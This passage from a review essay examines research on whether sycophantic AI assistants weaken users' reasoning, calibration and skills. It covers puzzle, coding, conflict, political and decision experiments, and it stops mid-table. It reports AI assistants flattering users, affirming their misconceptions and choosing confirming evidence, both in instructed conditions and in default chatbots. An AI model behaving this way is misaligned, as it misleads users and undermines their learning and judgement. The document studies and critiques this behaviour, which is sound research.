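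The puzzle does not account for the player's feelings, however, and Kasneci and Kasneci accept that blunt correction discourages some learners. A student who quits after being told five times that she is wrong gets no further practice. An agreeable tutor that keeps her working might help her more over a year, as long as it eventually corrects the mistake.

This is a good argument against harsh correction but a weaker one against correction in general, because the effect of feedback depends on how the tutor gives it. Leaving students to find every mistake themselves may not work either. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which the odds of revision were about three times as high with direct feedback as with prompts to reflect. Novices often couldn't act on the prompts.

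### Why effort might matter

The practice route begins with what psychologists call desirable difficulties, conditions that make practice feel harder but often produce more lasting learning. They help because the learner has to retrieve what she knows, monitor her work and correct her errors. Fan describes these efforts as part of how skill forms. A student adding one half and one third alone has to remember that the denominators must match, convert both fractions, and notice if the result looks odd. If an assistant writes 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6, it has done all of that for her.

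But for a student who has never seen fractions with different denominators, the same line of working is a worked example, and she might learn more from studying it than from being stuck for ten minutes. Greengrass describes a finding called the expertise reversal effect: guidance that helps a learner who lacks a mental framework for the task may become redundant or even disruptive once she has one. By that reasoning, ready-made answers should do the least harm when a student is just starting and more once she could solve the problem with some effort.

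In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) expect that people who learn with a capable assistant may appear to have learned more than they have. Tolman and Honzik found the reverse in rats, whose performance understated what they had learned.

### How unused skills fade

Experts, by contrast, already have the skill and could lose it. Skilled performance declines with disuse, and Macnamara and colleagues report that it declines more on tasks that demand more thought and less physical effort. They describe a study of pilots who had learned to fly by hand but then spent most of their careers using high levels of automation. The pilots were rusty but largely competent at scanning instruments and handling the controls. They did much worse at keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering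 the next steps and dealing with instrument failures.

Macnamara and colleagues expect AI assistants to cause more skill decay than autopilots do, because assistants take over much more of the thinking. This was an extrapolation, and in 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. They also suggest why experts might not notice the decay. A surgeon who stopped operating would expect to get worse, but one who operates every week with an assistant's guidance keeps succeeding and has no reason to suspect that some of their judgement is fading.

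Skills usually decay only partly. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76 per cent of the speed they had gained in training and 60 per cent of the improvement in their quality ratings. Stitching is largely manual, so reasoning may decay more than this.

Some skills fade much faster than others. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted a model of forgetting to four datasets and found that the fastest rate was about 25 times the slowest, with flying skills fading slowly and exam knowledge quickly. The datasets covered periods ranging from single sessions to months, so the rates are only roughly comparable. The fits are also weak evidence for the model, because each rate was set to reproduce the decline already observed.

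None of this implies that people would lose the ability to think. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 review by Cash, Kelly, Macnamara and Risko that separates practised skills from basic capacities such as working memory. Skills decay without practice. Training on particular tasks barely changes basic capacities, so the reviewers think that going without it probably wouldn't harm them either. Someone could forget how to do long division and still be able to relearn it.

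*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* presents a mathematical model in which the damage goes deeper. In the model, AI can alter the relation between fluid intelligence, which is reasoning in new situations, and crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge far enough, the model no longer has a stable level of ability. The paper describes irreversible decline as a modelling hypothesis, and the review's distinction between skills and capacities currently has more support.

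### Effort, patience and self-knowledge

People might also do worse alone because they give up sooner. Grace Liu and colleagues found signs of this in the trials reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, and they propose two explanations. One is that an assistant that finishes tasks in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder than it used to, and each time people delegate a task they are more tempted to delegate the next. The researchers compare this to the way people get used to improvements in their lives and stop noticing them.

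If that is the whole explanation, the person has lost patience but perhaps no skill. The effect might also wear off quickly, since people who got used to fast answers could presumably get used to slow ones again. A decline in either skill or patience could lower unaided scores soon after the assistant disappears, which matters a good deal for step 4 of the argument.

The other explanation is that people who rarely work alone don't find out what they can do. They might underestimate themselves and give up, or overestimate themselves and stop studying. Liu and colleagues focus on persistence, whereas Macnamara and colleagues worry about illusions of understanding, in which learners mistake a clear explanation for their own grasp of the subject. Both could be right about different people, but those who underestimate themselves need encouragement, while those who overestimate themselves need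 a test. Liu and colleagues offer their two mechanisms as possible explanations of their results and did not test either directly.

### When reliance feeds on itself

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, have turned the practice route into a model of skill. Let *s* be a learner's skill, from 0 to 1, *r* the share of tasks she delegates, and *a* the assistant's skill. In their main version, the two quantities change over time as follows:

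Rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) − *δrs*]

Rate of change of *r* = *κr*(1 − *r*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, working alone raises the learner's skill by an amount that depends on how far she is from perfect, and delegation lowers it at a rate set by *δ*. In the second, her reliance grows when the assistant outperforms her and shrinks when it does worse, at a speed set by *κ*.

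If reliance never changed, skill would settle at a single level. With *δ* = 2, a learner who always delegated 30 per cent of her tasks would end up at about 54 per cent of full skill. If reliance responds to results, the two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation. Small differences at the start can decide which one a learner reaches, and beginners are especially vulnerable because the assistant outperforms them from the first day. A better assistant leads more people to the low-skill outcome. The losses also take longer to show, because a learner without AI needs more time to overtake the assistant.

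The two extremes depend partly on the model's assumptions. Without AI, everyone in the model eventually reaches perfect skill, which overstates the benefit of unaided practice, and nobody chooses to practise for the sake of learning. The worked-example objection also affects the result. Huang and Vishnoi consider a version in which learners pick something up from the assistant's answers, at a rate *β*. The low-skill outcome then rises from zero to *βa*/(*β* + *δ*). If people learn from answers as fast as they forget, skill settles at half the assistant's level, and if they learn nine times as fast, at 90 per cent. With a very capable assistant, 90 per cent might be better than many people would manage alone. So the size of the danger depends heavily on how fast people learn from answers they did not work out, compared with how fast they forget.

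Economists reach similar conclusions without assuming that users are misled. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) model a worker who stops trying when further effort is no longer worthwhile. In the simplest case, each unit of AI help replaces one unit of effort. Because effort builds future skill, more help can eventually lower what the worker produces even with the AI. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model the effect on society. In their model, good personal advice can reduce people's effort to learn so much that the stock of general knowledge disappears. This happens only if effort responds strongly enough to AI help, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured that response. The objection is also fair to raise against Aouad and colleagues, because their results depend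 on how strongly effort responds too.

### Does flattery lead to less practice?

These models of practice don't include sycophancy. One hypothesis that would add it is that praise and agreement make people trust an assistant more, so they hand over more of their work and practise less. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) calls a version of this the "Cognitive Atrophy Hypothesis", claiming that emotionally tuned systems built for retention wear down users' resilience. But its evidence for lost ability concerns heavy use of AI in general and doesn't separate warm assistants from cold ones.

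In Huang and Vishnoi's model, learners who overrate the assistant delegate tasks they would have done better themselves, so more of them move towards the low-skill outcome. Flattery should have this effect if it makes an assistant seem more capable than it is.

But flattery also makes people think better of themselves, and in the same model a learner who overrates her own work delegates less. A student who hears that she has a gift for fractions may want to do the next problem herself. The hypothesis holds only if praise raises trust in the assistant more than self-confidence, and if the extra trust leads to delegation. It might not, because someone who enjoys approval might prefer to keep doing the work and showing it off.

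That student would still be at risk, for a reason unrelated to delegation. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, practice improves skill because an outside evaluator, such as a teacher, reports the learner's errors accurately. If the assistant marks her wrong answer of two fifths as correct, she doesn't get the feedback that makes practice useful. She could work through a whole sheet of fractions without help and get better only at applying the wrong rule.

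## Experiments that vary how agreeable the assistant is

In 2025 and 2026, several teams varied how agreeable an assistant was while people solved puzzles, repaired software, discussed politics or described a quarrel. Agreeable assistants often made people more confident, and in some tasks left their mistakes uncorrected. The size of the harm depends heavily on the comparison, because an agreeable assistant can be worse than a candid one and still better than no assistant. None of the teams tested how well people reasoned alone afterwards.

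### The number puzzle with real players

Batista and Griffiths tried out their theory on 557 people, using the version of Wason's puzzle in which the true rule is "all even". OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran the game as a chat that took about five minutes. Players saw 2-4-6, typed a guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. They did the same after each of two more triples. The five groups differed only in the assistant's instructions:

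| Assistant's instructions | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show triples from a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Show triples that break the player's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise and validate the player (nothing about triples) | 11.8% |
| Show triples that fit the player's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game (nothing further) | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot came last, far enough behind the random list to rule out chance. Its players also became 5.4 points more confident on average, while those who saw random triples became 56.8 points less confident. The players who saw random triples must therefore have started out at least 57 per cent sure on average, after seeing only 2-4-6. The random triples probably helped more people find the rule and helped many of the others realise that they hadn't.

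The closest test of agreement against disagreement gave a less clear result. Players whose triples fitted their guess found the rule less often than players whose triples broke it, but with roughly 100 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. Confidence did differ significantly, rising by 9.5 points in the first group and falling by 20.6 in the second.

Contradiction helped fewer people than one might expect. A player who guesses "rising by 2" and then sees 2-8-14 can switch to "rising by the same amount each time", which is also wrong. A random list can rule out many wrong guesses at once. If that explains the gap, a tutor who only contradicts the student's latest idea may help less than one who offers varied examples.

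Players whose assistant offered only flattery found the rule twice as often as those using the ordinary chatbot, although the difference amounts to about six people. This fits the theory that the assistant's choice of evidence does the damage and its compliments don't matter. It also raises doubt about whether the ordinary chatbot was being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a stated guess as a request for supporting examples.

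More players dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, against 1.8 per cent of those who saw agreeing triples. Even if every missing player is counted as failing, about a quarter of the random group found the rule, so the main result still holds. The confidence figures are less reliable, because the people who left may have felt differently from those who stayed. All players gave their last guess inside the chat, and none tried a new puzzle alone afterwards.

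### Novices with mistaken theories

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task much closer to real work. Twenty-four undergraduates, all beginners in machine learning, each had two faulty programs to repair. One program was meant to predict people's incomes and the other the quality of wines, and each contained four planted errors. Students had 10 to 15 minutes with each program, using a sycophantic chatbot for one and a corrective chatbot for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's misconceptions from another model that knew the solutions, but only the sycophantic one was told to go along with those misconceptions.

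On average, students achieved 49.3 per cent of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8 per cent with the sycophantic one. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied greatly, and some students did worse at the end of the program than at the start.

Students brought mistaken theories to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree, but over-reliance on advice that confirmed a misconception made up 47.4 per cent of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3 per cent with the corrective one. One student spent several rounds trying to get irrelevant code to run and later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Correction sometimes failed, as when another student dismissed an accurate diagnosis from the corrective chatbot and later rated the chatbot unreliable for insisting on it.

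Before and after each task, the students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Sycophancy lowered their accuracy when Bo and colleagues weighted each belief by the student's confidence in it, but had no significant effect on how many beliefs were correct. The clearest effect in the number puzzle was also on confidence. These results suggest that sycophancy harms calibration more than knowledge, at least over a quarter of an hour.

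Sycophancy lowered the confidence-weighted score by about 22 points among light chatbot users and about 4 among heavy users, although heavy users were no better at noticing it. The comparison is fragile because 15 of the 24 students used chatbots daily, leaving at most nine light users. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that habitual use makes people easier to mislead.

Seventeen of the 24 students, or 71 per cent, did not describe any difference in agreeableness between the chatbots. Twelve of them noticed no difference at all, and the other five mentioned differences such as formatting or depth of explanation. Some students blamed a bad session on their own poor questions.

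Two features of the design probably enlarged the gap. The corrective chatbot had indirect access to the solutions, so it was more like a tutor with the answer book than an ordinary assistant. Bo and colleagues also encouraged students to bring their own theories, because in pilot sessions the two chatbots behaved much alike when students only asked what was wrong with the code. A sycophantic chatbot can only agree with a view the student has stated, so a student who just wants the answer may get the same one from either chatbot.

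*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* looked for the same pattern with an ordinary assistant. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then after talking to GPT-4o. The assistant recommended about 0.26 more items that experts would have left out for each such item in a person's own list. People's final rankings were also worse when the advice repeated more of their errors. But the researchers did not vary how agreeable GPT-4o was, and people whose first rankings are worse may also ask worse questions.

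The researchers instead varied the training participants received. Everyone watched a short video that mentioned sycophancy, and about half then learned specific ways to counter it, such as keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt. Afterwards the assistant was much less likely to repeat one of their errors at the same place in the ranking, but it carried over as many errors as before.

### Who was in the wrong

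Judgement about other people has no answer book, which makes the experiments on it harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues ran three, with 2,405 participants in all. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical assistant over eight turns. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship:

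| Experiment | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warm style nor a label presenting the reply as a human's made a significant difference to these judgements. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent in the sycophantic condition. One likely reason is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

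The effects were weakest for real conflicts, where participants knew much more than the assistant did. Nobody had established who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants who became more sure of themselves may have been justified, and some who offered an apology may not have owed one.

A second difficulty is that Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. Much of the difference they found might have come from criticism making people doubt themselves more than they would have without any advice. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral assistant in a supplementary study for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict, those with a sycophantic assistant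 blamed the other person no more than those with a neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that agreement alone has less effect than Cheng and colleagues' main results imply, although the two studies measured slightly different outcomes.

*Science* published the experiments with a comment, *In defense of social friction* (2026), in which the social psychologist Anat Perry takes them as evidence that sycophantic AI distorts social judgement and behaviour. Myra Cheng, the lead researcher, goes further in an account from Stanford University (2026) and worries that sycophantic advice will make people worse at handling uncomfortable situations. That would be a loss of skill, but the experiments don't establish it, because they recorded only what people thought and intended shortly after a single conversation or reply.

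### Political certainty and self-image

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with the ordinary chatbot, one with a version that affirmed their views, and one with a version that questioned them. A control group discussed cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

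Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were also more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which usually occur together. Some chatbots supplied facts on one side of the issue, and others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's views, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. This fits the results of the number puzzle, in which selected examples misled people more than praise did. Removing an assistant's compliments could therefore make it less pleasant without making it much safer.

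Certainty about gun control is a poor measure of reasoning because there is no correct answer to compare it with. The inflated self-ratings matter more here, because people who overestimate their intelligence may see less need to check their work. But Rathje and colleagues collected those ratings right after a short chat. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) also point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the ordinary chatbots had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The changes came from versions explicitly told to agree or disagree.

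### A sycophantic assistant that improved decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the most important evidence on the other side. They took 30 kinds of decision from earlier research, such as estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings or dividing money with a stranger. Each of 1,510 Americans faced ten of them. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either at once or after up to four minutes with an assistant. The assistant was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

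The ordinary assistant was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who had no chat. They should have ended up further apart if the assistant had strengthened their leanings. The pattern was similar for moral and non-moral decisions and for simple and complex ones. On problems with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the assistant to move people's views further apart.

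With the more sycophantic version, people no longer moved towards the middle, and the gap between the two sides was about the same as with no chat. So the assistant's agreement pushed people towards their first leaning, as the critics feared, but with the ordinary assistant, useful information outweighed this effect.

This finding can be reconciled with the result from the number puzzle. In the puzzle, the assistant's triples were almost the only evidence a player had, and the ordinary chatbot did badly compared with an unbiased source. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared people who had an assistant with people who had no help at all. Someone estimating a tax bill can learn how the tax bands work even from an assistant that keeps calling the first estimate sensible.

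They also found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than others did. Together with Bo and colleagues' result on heavy users, this counts somewhat against the idea that regular use makes people more suggestible. It isn't conclusive, because people choose how much to use AI, and frequent users may have been better at questioning it from the start.

The participants also had the assistant's help when they made the better decisions. Nobody gave them another tax problem to do alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether they had learned anything.

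### Whether people prefer to be agreed with

Experiments on step 2, whether users trust agreeable assistants and return to them, seem to conflict because they compared the agreeable assistant with different alternatives.

Most people prefer agreement to criticism. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on imagined and real disputes, participants trusted the sycophantic assistant 6 to 9 per cent more than the critical one and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful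 advice.

Naveed and Fain found much the same when 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, users gave the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. They gave it 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the default. Users of the accuracy-first version lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9 per cent of discussions, compared with 3.6 per cent for the default, though they changed their opinions no more often. The accuracy-first instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to agree, so a more tactful version might have scored better.

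Naveed and Fain found that making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic produced no significant gain in respect, satisfaction or trust. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, and were, if anything, less willing to use it again. People appear fairly content with the amount of agreement they already get, so developers who follow users' preferences have little reason to increase it or, unfortunately, to reduce it.

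Sycophantic chatbots may appeal to users partly because their agreement is rarely obvious. Users who mistake it for an independent opinion have no particular reason to seek another. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. According to Stanford University, the models in Cheng and colleagues' research seldom wrote that the user was "right". When one user admitted deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. In the experiment that varied the label on the reply, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly influenced by its sycophancy.

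There is weaker evidence that people return to sycophantic assistants than that they like them. Most of it consists of ratings and stated intentions. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes Perry on how sycophantic comments make users "feel good", and people could plausibly go back for more of that feeling. But choosing which of three assistants to continue with, a few minutes after first using them, does not show that someone will keep using it out of habit.

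### Three weeks of agreement

Only one of these experiments lasted more than one session. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm.

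By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among users of the neutral assistant. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with others as before. They felt more understood by the assistant as the weeks went on, even though it stored no memory of earlier conversations.

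Compared with the neutral group, participants with the agreeable assistant showed no significant change in intellectual humility, which is roughly the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. They were also no more certain of their views after a conversation than the neutral group, though they were more certain than people whose assistant had challenged them. They did not become more inclined to rate themselves above the average person. This result is hard to reconcile with the inflated self-ratings Rathje and colleagues found after brief political chats. The inflation may wear off, or it may depend on the topic or on more forceful flattery.

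This is the best evidence available for step 2, because the preference for the assistant lasted for weeks. It is less informative about whether people would have kept coming back on their own, since participants earned a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions. It offers very little evidence for the later steps. Three weeks would have been long enough to look for a first sign of lost skill, but the surveys covered relationships, feelings and attitudes, and did not test reasoning.

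### The missing unaided test

The experiments support step 3 mainly when a user states a mistaken idea and has little except the assistant to check it against. Bo and colleagues' students and the players of the number puzzle were in that position. The researchers measured results during the task or immediately after it, but testing step 4 would require giving participants a new task without the assistant.

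Naveed and Fain came close to providing one. In their second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote each first draft alone, asked the assistant for feedback at least twice, and then revised the draft themselves. The assistant was told not to write or rewrite the email, so this was guided help.

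Sycophancy made no detectable difference to the finished emails. On a scale from 0 to 5, the improvement over the first draft ranged from 0.24 points with the most sycophantic version to 0.34 with the accuracy-first version, and final quality did not differ significantly once the researchers allowed for the quality of the first draft. Users of the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, against 7 for the mildly sycophantic version, but their emails were not measurably better. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and another language model graded the emails. Even so, the result suggests that an assistant can praise users generously and still give useful advice about an email.

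The second email could have been used to test step 4. People wrote its first draft without help, after a session of either candid or flattering feedback. If flattering feedback teaches less, the people who received it should have written weaker drafts than those who used the accuracy-first version. But Naveed and Fain's main analysis uses first drafts only as a baseline for measuring improvement. In any case, one session of feedback on one email is very little exposure.

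As of December 2026, no published trial seems to have varied an assistant's sycophancy and then tested people's skill without the assistant. Bo and colleagues could have done this by giving their students a third faulty program to work on without a chatbot. Step 5 would require repeating the same test months later.

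## Experiments on whether users check the assistant's answers

People who ask an ordinary assistant for an answer usually accept it, even when it is wrong. This supports the part of step 3 about checking, and it applies well beyond the sycophantic chatbots that misled the beginners in Bo and colleagues' study. But the rate at which people follow planted wrong answers overstates the harm, because some of them would have made the same mistakes alone. The harm looks a good deal smaller when researchers compare these people with a group that had no assistant.

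### Right and wrong answers at random

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They reserve "cognitive offloading" for delegation in which people keep thinking about the result. Their experiments used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 on its own.

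The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory, of whom 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window on each problem. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to about half of the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. Those with access to the assistant got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong.

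When the assistant was set to be wrong and people opened the chat, they accepted its wrong answer on 79.8 per cent of problems, which press reports have given as about 80 per cent. People opened the chat on only 52.8 per cent of the problems where the assistant was set to be wrong, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42 per cent of all such problems.

Many of the people who adopted the assistant's wrong answers would have been wrong anyway, since those answers tempt people even without the assistant. If access to the assistant made no difference when people left the chat closed, the 14-point fall in accuracy came entirely from the problems where they opened it, and accuracy on those problems fell by about 27 points. So of every 80 people who adopted a wrong answer, roughly 27 would otherwise have been right. The other 53 or so missed a chance to be corrected, but the assistant didn't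 make their answers worse.

Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the final answer alone. They counted it as surrender when someone opened the chat, received a wrong answer and adopted it, and as offloading when the person replaced it with the right one. Someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem and still found the assistant's explanation convincing would count as having surrendered. More than half the answers from people working alone were wrong, so thinking did not guarantee a right answer.

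### Deadlines, money and feedback

A deadline did not make people noticeably more likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers. In a second experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of them only 30 seconds per problem. These participants opened the chat on 49.9 per cent of problems, slightly less often than the others (53.9 per cent). When they opened it and the assistant was wrong, they followed its answer 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for the others.

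Money and feedback had more effect. In a third experiment with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the rest. Everyone also did one problem without the assistant:

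| Share of problems answered correctly | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Assistant available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers, but improved their unaided work even more. Compared with having no assistant, wrong answers from the assistant lowered people's scores by about 12 points under ordinary conditions and 19 points with pay and feedback. The unaided scores come from only one problem per person, so the difference between the two drops may be due to chance, but the incentives didn't remove the harm. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) likewise reports that this suppression persists when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

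The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. If the feedback caused most of the improvement, it may be hard to reproduce in ordinary use, where nobody tells users which answers were wrong.

Across the three experiments, people who reported more trust in AI were more easily misled, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less easily misled. If flattery makes people trust an assistant more, it might make them check its answers less. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after people had worked on the problems and did not try to change it, so people may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant.

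### How well people think they did

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. Most said they copied the questions into ChatGPT and relied heavily on its replies.

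This sounds like a harmful effect of AI, but a second experiment suggests otherwise. It included a group without ChatGPT, and everyone expected a bonus for estimating their own score accurately:

| Average out of 20 | With ChatGPT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

People overestimated themselves just as much without AI. They were also about equally poor at telling which of their answers were right. They were more confident in a right answer than in one of their own wrong answers 62 per cent of the time with ChatGPT and 61 per cent of the time without it. Random confidence ratings would give 50 per cent.

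The assistant did change who was overconfident. Without AI, weak performers usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Using a statistical model, Fernandes and colleagues found no such effect among ChatGPT users, although the lowest-scoring quarter still overestimated themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter did.

The finding on AI literacy needs similar caution. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, one of the researchers says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI did overestimate their scores more in both experiments, but the correlation was only about 0.2, or roughly 4 per cent of the variation. Participants also rated their own literacy, and someone who exaggerates their technical knowledge may well exaggerate their test score too,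 with or without an assistant.

Shaw and Nave did find that access to AI made calibration worse. In their first experiment, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 per cent and got about 51 per cent of the problems right. People without it were 65 per cent confident and got 46 per cent right. An assistant may raise confidence whether or not it is accurate, which would help reconcile this finding with the law-test results. On the law test, ChatGPT raised people's estimates of their scores by 3.5 points and their actual scores by 3.6, so the extra confidence was justified. It was not justified in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where the assistant was wrong half the time.

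Whether people mistake the assistant's ability for their own matters more to the skill-atrophy argument. Fernandes and colleagues asked their first group how many problems they could solve without AI, and the average answer was 11.6 both before and after the session. That estimate is probably too high, since people in an earlier study solved an average of 9.5 without AI, but an hour or less of successful help did not raise it.

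### When people get the assistant

People can also accept correct information from an assistant and reason less as a result. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, looked for this effect without planting any errors. Their 393 participants played members of a city council deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated if lawsuits were dropped. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision.

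Some participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot, which had access to the documents, for the first third of the time, the last third, or throughout. Others had no chatbot. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of their reliability, and lost points for errors, repetition and invention. The average scores were:

| Time allowed | Chatbot early | Throughout | Late | None |
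|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

People short of time did better with the chatbot from the start than when they got it near the end. With more time, those who began without it scored higher. The overall dependence on time is statistically strong, but none of the differences between the four 30-minute groups is significant on its own. The claim in the paper's abstract that early access "impaired" performance when time was sufficient is therefore a little too firm.

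The extra 20 minutes mostly benefited people who started without help. Compared with the 10-minute groups, their essays contained about two more arguments that were not in the chatbot's replies. People who had the chatbot from the start added almost none, even those who lost access after the first third and then worked alone for 20 minutes. They seem to have settled early on the arguments it gave them, though few copied its text directly.

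People who had the chatbot throughout also showed signs of checking less. When given 30 minutes, they correctly judged the reliability of 34 per cent of the documents, compared with 44 per cent for people without it. They recalled the main ideas of about two of the seven documents, compared with three. People took the recall test without the chatbot, but it measured their memory of this case, not their ability to reason about a new one.

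When given 30 minutes, participants with late access to the chatbot wrote less one-sided essays than people with no chatbot, and made just as many arguments. Some had drafted a one-sided case and then asked the chatbot for the pros and cons. But nearly a third of this group described using it for confidence or reassurance, and a sycophantic chatbot might have given them that without mentioning the other side.

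### Radiologists and wrong advice

Professionals follow wrong advice too, a problem known as automation bias in research on aviation and medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

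| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when suggestion was right | When suggestion was wrong |
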